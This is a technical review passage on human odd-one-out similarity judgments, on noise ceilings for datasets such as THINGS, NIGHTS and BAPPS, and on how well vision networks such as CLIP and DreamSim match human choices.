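Hebart and colleagues had many more answers per triplet. They used three sets of triplets, each judged repeatedly by different workers, and calculated the average share of the most common answer. It was 68.91% for the earliest set, with 25 answers per triplet before exclusions, and 68.74% and 67.67% for the two later sets, with 40. Each figure has a margin of about one percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling. They take the similar figures as a sign that data quality held up between the first round of collection and the later ones. The overestimate is smaller with 40 answers, so the later figures should be slightly lower even if data quality did not change.

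Averages over many people are much more stable than single answers. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports 80 answers to each of 300 THINGS triplets from people told to focus on the object, and 80 more from people told to focus on the entire image. The answers had correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 within the two groups and 0.87 between them, so the instruction probably made little difference. These correlations are not comparable with a ceiling of 68%, which applies to predicting one person's answer.

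When the same worker judged a triplet twice, the two answers matched 86.34% of the time, far above the roughly 68.74% consistency for different people. The 73.6% choice probability in the earlier discussion of the softmax rule could mean either that each person wavers or that people hold different but steady views. The repeated judgments support the second explanation. If people did not differ, one person's two answers would match only as often as the answers of two different people, which is less than 68% of the time.

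The 86.34% figure is most naturally read as the share of repeats on which a worker gave the same answer. On that reading, one person's two answers differed 13.7% of the time. Two different people agree less often than the ceiling, so they must disagree at least 32% of the time. On these figures, people's own inconsistency explains less than half of the disagreement between them.

Hebart and colleagues call this figure an upper bound because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 trials, or about a minute at the median speed, so some workers would have remembered their earlier answer. If they remembered and repeated a third of their answers, the rest would have matched only 79.5% of the time. A repeat after a week would better test whether people's judgments are stable.

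The paper also does not specify how the researchers scored the repeats. If they used the share of the most common answer, as they did when comparing different workers, two matching answers would count as 100% and two different ones as 50%. An average of 86.34% would then mean that only 72.7% of repeats matched, and the evidence for stable individual differences would be much weaker.

### Different ceilings for the same dataset

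Papers cite several ceilings for THINGS. In their 2022 alignment study, Muttenthaler and colleagues give 67.22%, with a margin of 1.04 points, and credit it to the 2020 analysis of the first 1.46 million choices. They say it is based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The earliest set in THINGS-data matches that description, but Hebart and colleagues report a ceiling of 68.91% for it.

Neither paper explains the difference. One plausible cause is that the THINGS-data team partly revised its rules for excluding workers. Excluding more careless workers would raise agreement, and having fewer answers per triplet would increase the figure's upward bias.

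In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) use 66.67% as the ceiling and also cite the 2020 analysis, again without explaining the difference. The figure is two-thirds to two decimal places, so someone may have rounded the original ceiling to "two-thirds" and that was later written as 66.67%, but this is a guess.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, report 67.8%, using a clearly different method in which they predicted each person's answer from the other people's answers. They describe 30 participants per triplet, whereas Hebart and colleagues planned 25 or 40 answers, though exclusions from the larger sets could have left about 30.

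How close a model appears to the ceiling depends on which ceiling is used. VICE scores about 64%, which is 2.7 points below a ceiling of 66.67% but 4.9 points below one of 68.91%. Anyone claiming that a model has nearly reached the THINGS ceiling should therefore state which figure they are using.

Avitan and Golan needed their estimate to make artificial answers, generated by neural networks, as variable as people's. They adjusted each network's softmax temperature until its sampled answers to the repeated triplets matched the estimate of 67.8%. Otherwise, the artificial answers could have been much more or less predictable than real ones.

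### Predicting each person from the others

Avitan and Golan use the leave-one-out ceiling. For each triplet, the researcher sets aside one person's answer, finds the most common answer among the others, and checks whether the two match, then repeats this for every person and averages the results. This removes the upward bias because each person's answer is excluded from the prediction it is compared with.

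The leave-one-out score is slightly too low, because the most common answer in a limited group can differ from the most common answer in the population. Suppose 25 people split 10, 9 and 6, and each person's answer is predicted from the most common answer among the other 24. Leaving out one of the ten creates a 9–9–6 tie, so a random tie-break matches that person half the time. Leaving out anyone else keeps the ten in front, and the prediction is wrong. The score is therefore 5 out of 25, or 20%, while the most common answer has a 40% share. Near-ties like this pull the average down, but the effect shrinks as the group grows.

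Researchers can report the ceiling as a range. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people chose which of two sentences they favoured. Predicting each person's choices from the majority of the other nine gave the lower bound, and including the person's own vote gave the upper bound. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applies the same method to rankings of face pairs. It combines people's rankings by averaging the ranks and then ranking the averages, which gives the single ranking with the highest average correlation with everyone's.

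According to *Controversial stimuli* (2019), the true model should do at least as well as the lower bound, which is the leave-one-out estimate. A model that scores above this estimate may have found the most common answer more reliably than a small group of people can, but it has not surpassed human perception.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out when these bounds hold for brain recordings. When the recordings are repeats of the same underlying response, the leave-one-out estimate approaches the true ceiling from below. The estimate that includes the held-out recording approaches it from above, unless that recording is much less noisy than the rest. When the recordings come from people whose brains respond differently, both estimates can be too low, because brain models usually make a separate prediction for each person.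 Maier and colleagues note that methods with one shared prediction, such as representational similarity analysis, avoid this problem. An odd-one-out model should avoid it too, because it predicts the same choice for everyone.

### How a model can beat the human score

A model can exceed a leave-one-out ceiling by a wide margin if researchers score it against the majority answer instead of individual answers. Suppose people split 60–40 between two images and nobody picks the third. A model that always gives the more common answer matches 60% of individual answers, which is the true ceiling for single answers. The majority of five people picks that same image 68.3% of the time, so the model scores 68.3% against that majority.

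The human score comes from a harder comparison. The majority of four people, with ties broken at random, picks the commoner image 64.8% of the time. A fifth person matches it with probability

0.6 × 0.648 + 0.4 × 0.352 = 53.0%

The model is 15 points ahead of the human score, although all it knows is which answer is more common. With more people per triplet the gap grows:

| People per triplet | Model against the majority of all | One person against the majority of the others |
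|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.3% | 53.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 56.7% |
| very many | 100% | 60% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) make this comparison for Levels, a dataset with five answers per triplet. On triplets of broadly different objects, people scored 61.92% against the majority of the other four answers, while models trained on human-like judgments scored 65.70% to 68.56% against the majority of all five. The researchers conclude that the models were closer to the average response than people were to one another. This is a fair description, but it does not mean that the models exceeded the best possible score.

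A model scored against the majority answer needs a different ceiling, which is how often another group of people would produce the same majority answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses 86.3% as this kind of ceiling for one odd-one-out test. After rounding, this matches the THINGS figure for one person's repeated answers, but that figure measures the consistency of an individual rather than of a group's most common answer.

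The same work also raises the baseline above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. In that test, the odd one out was in one position 39% of the time, so a model that always chose that position would score 39%. Several small models that process both images and text did almost exactly this. Models scored on the similarities between their representations cannot benefit from position.

### Differences between people and groups

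The 68% ceiling applies to models that predict the same choice for every participant on a given triplet. A model that also took the participant's identity as input could score higher, and Hebart and colleagues suggest using the THINGS triplets to model individual participants. Because each participant made only about 380 choices, such a model would probably have to keep the shared dimensions and fit only how much weight each participant gives them.

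Pooling can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 90% of younger people pair the knife with the candelabra, while 90% of older people pair the table with the candelabra. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled split is 50–50 and the ceiling is 50%, even though it is 90% within each group. A model that matched younger people perfectly would score the same as one that matched older people perfectly, and both would appear to have no room for improvement.

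Hebart and colleagues leave open whether judgments in the THINGS triplets differ by age and gender. The Levels sample is narrower, since participants had to be between 18 and 50 and fluent in English. Muttenthaler and colleagues list possible systematic variation across individuals and cultures as a limitation of their 2025 work. A high ceiling would not rule out such variation, because people recruited in the same way may agree with one another and still differ from people elsewhere.

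The comparison of the two instructions suggests a way to test for group differences. Researchers could, for example, give the same triplets to speakers of two languages and check whether answers agree less between the groups than within each. For this test, many answers to each of a few hundred triplets would be more useful than one answer to each of millions.

### Careless and automated answers

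Some of the disagreement that lowers the ceiling has nothing to do with perception. If 10% of the THINGS answers were random clicks, a measured ceiling of 68% would correspond to about 72% among attentive people. The 68% would still be the right limit for a model tested on the same answers, since they include the random clicks, but it would understate how much attentive people agree.

When the same person repeated a trial, the two answers matched 86.34% of the time, so at most about 20% of people could have been clicking at random. A random clicker repeats an answer a third of the time, and the 20% limit assumes everyone else is perfectly consistent. The real share is probably much lower, since attentive people also change their minds.

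Unlike the THINGS team, the Levels team checked whether participants answered correctly, using 16 catch trials among 330 experimental ones. Each catch trial showed two images from one class and one from another, and everyone in a pilot study had agreed on the answer. The researchers excluded 19 people who got fewer than 90% of the catch trials right and nine who ran out of time on more than ten trials.

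Catch trials of this kind are poor at detecting automated answers. The Levels team chose them partly because a model was confident about them, so a participant who used an AI model to answer every trial would probably get them right.

Automated answers could do more damage than random clicks, because copies of one model tend to give the same answer. Suppose people split 60–40 on a triplet and a single model supplies 20% of the answers. If the model always gives the more common answer, that answer's share rises to 68%, and people seem more consistent than they are. If it always gives the less common answer, that answer's share rises to 52%, and it becomes the majority answer. Researchers who then compared a similar model with these data would partly be measuring agreement between the two models.

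This is unlikely to have affected the THINGS triplets much, because Hebart and colleagues published them in February 2023, before chatbots that accept images were widely available. It could have affected datasets collected online since then.

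## Vision networks compared with human choices, 2022 to 2026

SPoSE and VICE come within a few percentage points of the THINGS ceiling, but only for photographs that people have already judged. Neural networks can process any photograph, but they match people's choices less well. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested more than 70 pretrained networks in their alignment study, first posted in 2022, and most of the zero-shot scores were between 37% and 54%. Several later comparisons follow their method.

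### Better classifiers were no closer to people

Most of the networks were classifiers trained on ImageNet. Seven others were self-supervised, meaning they learned from the ImageNet photographs without labels. The study also included CLIP, two similar image–text models (ALIGN and BASIC), and ViT-G/14, a very large network that had learned to sort about three billion images into some 30,000 classes. The human data were the first 1.46 million THINGS choices.

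A network's accuracy on ImageNet was almost uncorrelated with its zero-shot score (correlation 0.099). AlexNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly and matched 50.5% of human choices, while NASNet-L labels 80.8% correctly and matched 51.7%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues checked whether the odd-one-out format itself was responsible. They built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs whose classes form 20 broad groups. Two images in each triplet came from one group and the third from another, so the labels determined the right answer. Models' accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with their ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers are better at finding an odd one out defined by category, but this doesn't make them better at predicting which image people will pick.

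### Objective and data mattered, size did not

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | After linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet labels | 71.6% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard objective | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet labels | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
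| SimCLR | ImageNet, no labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective, the quantity a network is trained to improve, by comparing versions of ResNet-50 that differed in little else. Label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the right label, gave a zero-shot score of 45.8%. The standard objective gave 50.9%, and cosine softmax, which classifies images by the direction of their lists and ignores their length, gave 52.8%. The three versions' ImageNet accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

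Networks with different architectures trained with the standard objective all scored about 50% to 52%, even though their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 72% to 81%. The number of parameters (the values a network learns in training) was also unrelated to the score.

Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2 scored 47% to 48%. They learn to match altered copies of the same photograph and to separate different photographs. SwAV and Barlow Twins, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe as learning only from the matching copies, scored about 42% despite higher ImageNet accuracy.

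The effect of training data is harder to isolate because the image–text models differ from the ImageNet classifiers in both data and objective. In one fairly clean comparison, ViT-B/16's score rose from 38.3% to 44.6% when it was trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. ViT-G/14, trained on labels alone, still matched the image–text models after probing, which suggests that large, varied data can help about as much as training with text.

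### How the layer and the similarity measure change a score

Zero-shot scores also depend on which layer researchers use. A classifier's last layer has one number per class, computed from the features in the layer before it. The last layer consistently matched people better in classifiers trained with the standard objective, but the layer before it often matched them better with other objectives. Earlier layers generally did worse in the networks where researchers tested them.

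Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better score from the last two layers of ImageNet classifiers but used one fixed layer for the other networks, which slightly favours the classifiers. Using dot products instead of cosine similarity would have lowered some scores.

For these reasons, AlexNet's lead over CLIP ViT-L/14 in the zero-shot column is weak evidence that AlexNet's representation is more human-like. On triplets where VICE predicted that people would nearly all agree, CLIP models made almost no errors, while most ImageNet networks got 10% to 30% wrong. The CLIP models' errors were mostly on less clear triplets, and an average over all triplets does not show this difference.

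### The linear probe

Muttenthaler and colleagues next fitted a linear probe to each network. The probe multiplies an image's list of numbers, x, by a square matrix W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the network's features. The similarity of images i and j becomes the dot product of Wx_i and Wx_j. With choice probabilities from the softmax rule, fitting then reduces

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(chosen pair) + λ Σ W_kl²

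Here n is the number of training triplets and W_kl is one entry of the matrix. The second term penalises large entries, and the researchers tried several values of λ for each network.

For the 4,096 features of VGG-16, a probe of this kind has a matrix with 16.8 million entries, enough to memorise answers about particular photographs. The researchers therefore split the data by object instead of by triplet. They put two-thirds of the objects in a training group and the rest in a test group, and discarded every triplet that mixed the groups. The chance that all three objects are in the training group is (2/3)³, or 8/27, which leaves about 433,000 triplets for fitting. For the test group it is 1/27, which leaves about 54,000. Two-thirds of the choices went unused, but the probe was tested only on photographs it had not been fitted to. The researchers repeated this with three different splits.

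The image–text models and ViT-G/14 reached 60% to 61.5%, compared with 64% for VICE. The gap of about three points is partly because the probes had to generalise to new photographs, whereas the researchers had fitted VICE to other choices about the same photographs it was tested on.

Probing changed the other conclusions little. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still weak, at 0.222, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored about 56%. The image–text models scored similarly to one another, although their training datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to close the gap, and that networks might need other forms of supervision.

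The probes also worked on the multi-arrangement datasets from Cichy and King, which use different photographs and a different task from THINGS. Applying the probes unchanged substantially raised the rank correlations between the networks' similarity matrices and the human ones on both datasets. This is good evidence that the probes had learned something general about how people judge similarity. Networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection meant to make networks more human-like, gained less than ImageNet networks with the same architecture.

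### What a probed score shows about the network

Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, one for how animal-like the object is and one for how bright the background is. The cat gets (1, 0), the dog (1, 3) and the candelabra (0, 3). The dot products are 1 for the cat and the dog, 0 for the cat and the candelabra, and 9 for the dog and the candelabra, so the network's odd one out is the cat. A probe that triples the first number and divides the second by ten changes the products to 9, 0 and 0.09, which makes the candelabra the odd one out.

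The network's representation already contained information about the animals, but its own similarities depended mostly on the background. A high probed score shows that a linear transformation can recover the information people use, but the original representation may still group objects differently than people do.

Avitan and Golan tested whether probed scores can at least identify the right network. Their method, called model recovery, uses artificial answers from a known source:

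1. Fit a probe to the human THINGS choices for each of 20 networks.
2. Select one probed network and sample artificial answers from its choice probabilities, with about as much variability as human answers.
3. Fit new probes for all 20 networks to the artificial answers.
4. Check whether the network that produced the answers predicts held-out ones best.

They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The method succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million training triplets. Reducing every network to 500 features, so that all the probes had the same number of entries, did not help.

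The errors were also systematic. One CLIP network was repeatedly the best match for answers that another network had produced. Networks were especially hard to identify when their similarities had to change a lot to fit human choices. In a larger set of 30 networks, the method identified even the broad type of training (with labels, without labels, or with text) only 73.7% of the time.

A lead of half a point between two probed networks is therefore weak evidence about which is the better model of human perception. The five-point gap between ImageNet and image–text models is stronger evidence of a difference in prediction, but it doesn't establish that people and CLIP represent objects in the same way. Avitan and Golan found that less flexible probes, such as those that only reweight existing features, made networks easier to tell apart but predicted human choices less well. Since no real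 experiment includes the true model of human perception among its candidates, they regard success in such simulations as necessary but not sufficient.

### Animals, vehicles, sports and royal objects

Overall scores also hide large differences between concepts. To measure these differences, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They assigned each triplet to the VICE dimension on which the most similar pair had the highest combined value. For example, a triplet in which people pair a cat with a dog would usually count towards an animal dimension.

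Before probing, no group of networks was best at everything. Image–text models did well on one animal dimension, where ImageNet networks did worst. The ImageNet networks may have done badly because ImageNet has many separate classes for breeds and species, so its classifiers learn to keep animals apart. The order was nearly reversed for vehicles, where ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best and image–text models were among the worst. The best ImageNet network also beat ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

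Probing made the results more uniform. Image–text models and ViT-G/14 now had the highest accuracy for almost every concept, with the largest leads for sports equipment and royal objects. They still did worse than ImageNet networks on a few, including outdoor objects and powdery things.

The researchers also predicted each VICE dimension directly from the networks' features. For most networks, the features explained more than 70% of the variation in the leading dimensions, but less in the minor ones. Minor dimensions, such as royal objects and sports equipment, affect relatively few choices, so a network could represent them much better and hardly improve its overall score.

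### Extracting dimensions from a network

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, published in a journal in 2025, extracted dimensions from networks' choices as well as human ones, treating each network as if it were a participant. The main analysis used VGG-16 and 24,102 photographs, 13 for each THINGS object. The researchers used dot products to compute the network's odd one out in 20 million random triplets. They then fitted VICE separately to these answers and to the 4.7 million human ones.

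The network and people had similar numbers of dimensions, 70 and 68 respectively. Many of the network's dimensions were easy to name, such as food, roundness or the colour green. Two raters classified all the dimensions without knowing their source. They classified most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning about what objects are, and a larger share of the network's as visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP.

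The network and human similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. Some individual dimensions matched much better, at up to 0.80, but even close matches could differ in content. For example, the network's version of an animal dimension also gave high scores to cages and mesh, and low scores to some animals. The overall match depended on many dimensions, since 40 of the network's dimensions were needed to explain 95% of the variance they shared with human similarity.

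The researchers removed dimensions one at a time for 10 million triplets and measured how the choice probabilities changed, to find out which dimensions decided each choice. Semantic dimensions made up most of the list, and they dominated human choices even more strongly. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the network made the same choice as humans but relied on different dimensions, and odd-one-out accuracy counts those triplets as successes.

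The network judged 13 photographs per object and gave perfectly consistent answers, whereas people judged one photograph per object and often disagreed, so the comparison was not quite like for like. More data had already split broad SPoSE dimensions into finer ones, so the network's larger and cleaner dataset may have revealed visual distinctions that the human data were too noisy to show. This is less likely to explain the difference between CLIP and VGG-16 if both had the same kind of simulated data.

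### Dimensions that many networks share

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* looked for dimensions that recur across 162 networks. The researchers computed each network's similarity matrix for 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 per object, and broke it down into 50 non-negative dimensions. They matched each dimension to its counterpart in every other network and averaged the agreement, after correcting for chance, to get a universality score. The score is near 1 for a dimension that recurs in almost every network and near 0 for one specific to a single network.

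The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions matched only partly. People who saw the top photographs for a sample of dimensions found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. The most universal dimensions mostly concerned meaning, sometimes combined with appearance.

The team then divided each network's dimensions into a more universal half and a more specific half and predicted the human THINGS choices from each. The universal halves averaged 42% accuracy and the specific halves 37%. Both figures are low partly because each half has only 25 dimensions. Across networks, average universality correlated at 0.76 with accuracy in predicting human choices.

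A family of 25 networks trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise from images, may inflate that correlation. All 25 had low universality, and if they also predicted human choices poorly, they would strengthen the correlation without adding much evidence about ordinary networks. The comparison of halves avoids this problem because both halves come from the same network.

Architecture, training data, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. The correlation between universality and the number of parameters, for example, was 0.08. The evidence on the training objective is less clear. Within the family of 25, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry or simple image features. Comparisons among other self-supervised and image–text networks found no significant differences, but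 each included only nine or ten networks and could easily have missed a real difference.

### Generative and discriminative training

Most networks in these comparisons learned by discriminative training, which rewards a network for assigning the right label to an image. Generative training instead rewards it for learning which images are likely. Comparisons of the two usually involve networks that also differ in architecture and data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, therefore used one type of network that can do both. Its training maximises

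α × G + (1 − α) × D

where D measures how well the network predicts labels and G measures how probable it makes the training images, rescaled so that the two have comparable influence. They trained networks at 11 settings of α, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and compared them with people on six tests.

The best value of α was always between the extremes, from about 0.3 for using the same image regions as people to about 0.8 for matching their uncertainty about labels. In the test closest to this report's subject, people choose which distorted version of an image patch is more similar to a reference, and the network with α = 0.6 best matched their choices. On a related test of predicting whether people can notice a distortion, that network scored 57.5%, just behind the best discriminative network at 58.4%.

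A purely generative network never learns to assign labels, so it was bound to do badly on the tests that depend on classification. Its shortfall on distorted patches is more informative. None of the six tests used THINGS or another set of odd-one-out choices about different objects, so the best mixture for such choices is unknown. However, Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Linhardt and colleagues that latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, matched people no better than ImageNet classifiers did on odd-one-out tasks.

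### Is scale enough?

The 2022 conclusion combined two findings: larger ImageNet networks matched human choices no better than smaller ones, and image–text models trained on billions of images matched them no better than those trained on hundreds of millions. Later evidence supports the first finding for similar networks, but not a general rule that size doesn't matter.

Newer networks are not always more human-like on THINGS. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 15 image networks zero-shot on 500 triplets, scoring how often each matched the most common human answer. A small CLIP model scored 49.8%, ahead of the newer SigLIP2 (43.4%) and DINOv2 (43.2%). With 500 triplets, each score has a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points, so CLIP's lead over these two is probably real, but many smaller differences in the test are not reliable. Most of the networks were medium-sized, so this is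 a better test of newer training methods than of size.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that agreement with people rose with model size in most of the model families they tested, both for odd-one-out choices about their generated images and for reference-based choices from other datasets. They used different images and models, so their result is compatible with the flat results for ImageNet classifiers, but it shows that the 2022 finding does not hold in general.

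Part of the gap to the noise ceiling that remained in 2022 may also have come from the fitting rather than the networks. Avitan and Golan repeated the probing with about three times as many human choices and a penalty that kept the matrix closer to the original representation. Several networks then came near the ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. Fine-tuning on human judgments also improves the match, and Muttenthaler and colleagues later found that it left no significant differences between the models they trained.

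### Different measures rank networks differently

The rankings in the 2022 study were fairly stable. Across networks, zero-shot and probed accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.774 when both used the layer before the class scores. The two multi-arrangement datasets also led to the same conclusions about training objective, training data and model size.

Agreement is much weaker across different kinds of test. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, analysed scores from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with primate brains and behaviour. Across 80 networks and 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

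They also added the odd-one-out scores from the 2022 study for the 42 networks that had results on every measure. Although these scores come from behaviour, they correlated more with measures of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural measures or with later visual areas. The behavioural tests in Brain-Score mostly measure how people and networks classify images, including distorted ones, so they measure something different from the odd-one-out task. With only 42 networks, the individual correlations are also uncertain.

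*More Accurate, Less Human* found a similar pattern in behaviour alone. Across 45 models, the rank correlations between its four tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the best image network at picking the odd one out among three colours but ordinary with objects, while CLIP was the reverse. A ranking can also fail because too many networks tie. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models match recordings from human visual cortex about equally well.

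In the 162-network analysis, universality predicted both human choices and activity in a high-level visual area of macaque monkeys, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.74. The two measures could still rank the best networks differently, because these correlations were calculated across a very varied set of networks. For choosing a model of human object similarity, a network's score on that task, with similar images, is therefore a better guide than its place in a general ranking.

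## NIGHTS and Levels: datasets for finer distinctions, 2023 to 2025

A random THINGS triplet almost always shows three unrelated objects, such as a cat, a table and a candelabra. No triplet shows two photographs of the same kind of object, because workers saw only one photograph of each kind. The THINGS choices are therefore nearly useless for checking whether a network ranks the similarities among three photographs of dogs as people do.

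Two later datasets address this differently. NIGHTS (2023) contains comparisons between images of the same subject and includes only the triplets on which everyone agreed. Levels, collected in 2024 and published in 2025, contains both broad and fine comparisons and includes those on which people disagreed.

### How the NIGHTS images were made

NIGHTS stands for Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity. Fu and colleagues generated its images with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, using the prompt "An image of a" followed by a category. About 55% of the categories came from ImageNet and the rest from collections of flowers, food, scenes and everyday objects. They left out categories such as "man" and "baby", which tended to produce malformed images, so human faces appear in under 0.5% of the dataset.

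Each triplet has a reference image and two candidates, all generated from the same prompt. If the prompt is "An image of a dog", the three dogs may differ in pose, camera angle, colour or background. A person picks the candidate more like the reference, and with two candidates, guessing scores 50%.

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 50 triplets in about three minutes for $0.50, or roughly $10 an hour. Ten extra trials served as checks, with one candidate identical to the reference and the other from an unrelated prompt. About 20% of workers failed at least one check, and Fu and colleagues discarded all of those workers' answers. Someone clicking at random would pass all ten checks once in 1,024 attempts, whereas about one random session in ten would have stayed in the ImageNet-HSJ data.

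### Keeping only the unanimous triplets

Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and collected votes over ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. They ignored votes from workers who failed a check but kept the triplets. The number of triplets fell to 81,096 in the second round, 43,904 in the fifth and 20,019 in the tenth. Each remaining triplet has at least six unanimous votes, and the average is seven. The votes cost $4,780 in all, or about 24 cents per remaining triplet.

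The aim was to capture judgments that are automatic and shared by everyone. Unanimity is good evidence that a judgment is shared but weaker evidence that it is automatic, since people can also reach the same answer by thinking carefully.

The filter is strict, but some ambiguous triplets still get through by luck:

| Share of people who prefer one candidate | Chance of seven unanimous votes |
|---|---|
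| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 21.0% |
| 90% | 47.8% |
| 99% | 93.2% |

Filtering also raises the score a model can reach. Suppose people split 90–10 on half of the original triplets and 60–40 on the other half. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches 75% of individual votes. Requiring seven unanimous votes keeps 47.8% of the 90–10 triplets but only 3.0% of the 60–40 triplets, so the 90–10 triplets make up 94% of the filtered dataset. The same model matches 99.7% of the recorded answers. If new people judged the same triplets, the model would match only 88% of their answers, because about one in ten would still choose the less popular answer on each 90–10 triplet.

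A score of 96% on NIGHTS is therefore not comparable with a score on THINGS, where disagreement between people limits every model to about 68%. As Wang and colleagues filtered their own triplets to remove those on which annotators disagreed, every model's agreement with people rose, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. So filtering may do little harm to comparisons between models, at least for images like theirs. But it removes all record of which triplets people find difficult, so NIGHTS cannot be used to test whether a model is uncertain about the same triplets as people.

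### The same-or-different check

Fu and colleagues also ran a test that left less room for interpretation. People saw four images one after another, each for half a second, with one-second gaps. They then judged whether the first and third were identical, and whether the second and fourth were. Interleaving the pairs made people rely on a brief first impression of each image.

Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority answer. People called 20.4% of the pairs identical when they were different. The researchers kept the triplets in which people judged exactly one candidate identical to the reference, and checked whether models placed that candidate closer to the reference. Models that did well on the main task also tended to do well on this test, which suggests that the NIGHTS choices do not depend on one particular way of asking. The evidence is limited because these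 triplets came from the unanimous set and one candidate was almost a copy of the reference.

It is unclear whether this check covered 411 triplets, as the paper's text states, or 137 triplets made of 411 images, as one of its tables states. The payments support the smaller number. Workers received $156 in total, at $2 for every 48 pairs of different images, which comes to 3,744 judgments. If 20.4% of these were "identical", there were about 764 such answers. A pair needed two of them for a majority, so at most 382 pairs could have passed as identical, too few for 411 triplets.

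### BAPPS and the problem of close votes

Before NIGHTS, a common test of this kind was BAPPS, the Berkeley Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset from 2018. Chang Ortega and colleagues used it for their distorted-patch test. It contains nearly half a million judgments, based on figures from Fu and colleagues. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, and both candidates are copies of the reference damaged by, for example, blur or noise, so a person comparing them never has to weigh a dog's pose against its colour.

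Scores on BAPPS are much lower than on NIGHTS because BAPPS keeps the triplets that people disagreed about. Wang and colleagues report 68.4% for LPIPS, a similarity measure trained on BAPPS, and 68.3% for DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues trained on NIGHTS. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reaches 68.8%. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a human ceiling of 83%. If that is the average share of five votes that went to the more popular answer, it is too high, because having so few votes inflates this average.

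Hepburn, Santos-Rodgriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice*, object to scoring a model only by whether it picks the same candidate as most people, because this treats a unanimous vote like a near-tie. They instead estimate, from the model's two distances, the probability P that a person picks a given candidate. They then calculate how likely the actual votes were:

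P(n of M votes) = [M! / (n!(M − n)!)] × Pⁿ × (1 − P)^(M − n)

Suppose five people vote 5–0 on one triplet and 3–2 on another. A model that gives the winner a 90% chance both times assigns these results probabilities of 59% and 7%. A model that gives the winner 90% on the first triplet and 60% on the second assigns them 59% and 35%. Both models pick the winner each time, but only the second model's predictions reflect how close the second vote was. Scoring models by the probability they assign to the vote split would have little use on NIGHTS, where every recorded vote is unanimous.

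### Where models stand on NIGHTS

The leading score on NIGHTS is still that of DreamSim, from 2023. These are results from Fu and colleagues' original tests and from Wang and colleagues' tests in 2026:

| Model | Tested | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (compares pixels) | 2023 | 57.1% |
| LPIPS | 2023 | 70.7% |
| LPIPS | 2026 | 76.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2023 | 83.1% |
| DISTS (compares structure and texture) | 2023 | 86.0% |
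| Qwen3-VL-8B embedding | 2026 | 87.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 2023 | 90.1% |
| TPIPS (Wang and colleagues' own model) | 2026 | 94.0% |
| DreamSim | 2023 and 2026 | 96.2% |

The 2026 observer model roughly ties with DISTS and trails DreamSim, which has an advantage because it was trained on other NIGHTS triplets. Wang and colleagues made TPIPS by fine-tuning the Qwen model in the table on only their own data. However, they note that the training data of some recent vision-language models include NIGHTS, so the 94.0% score may come from a model already trained on some of the dataset. The two LPIPS scores probably differ because the papers used different versions or image sizes, though neither paper explains the gap.

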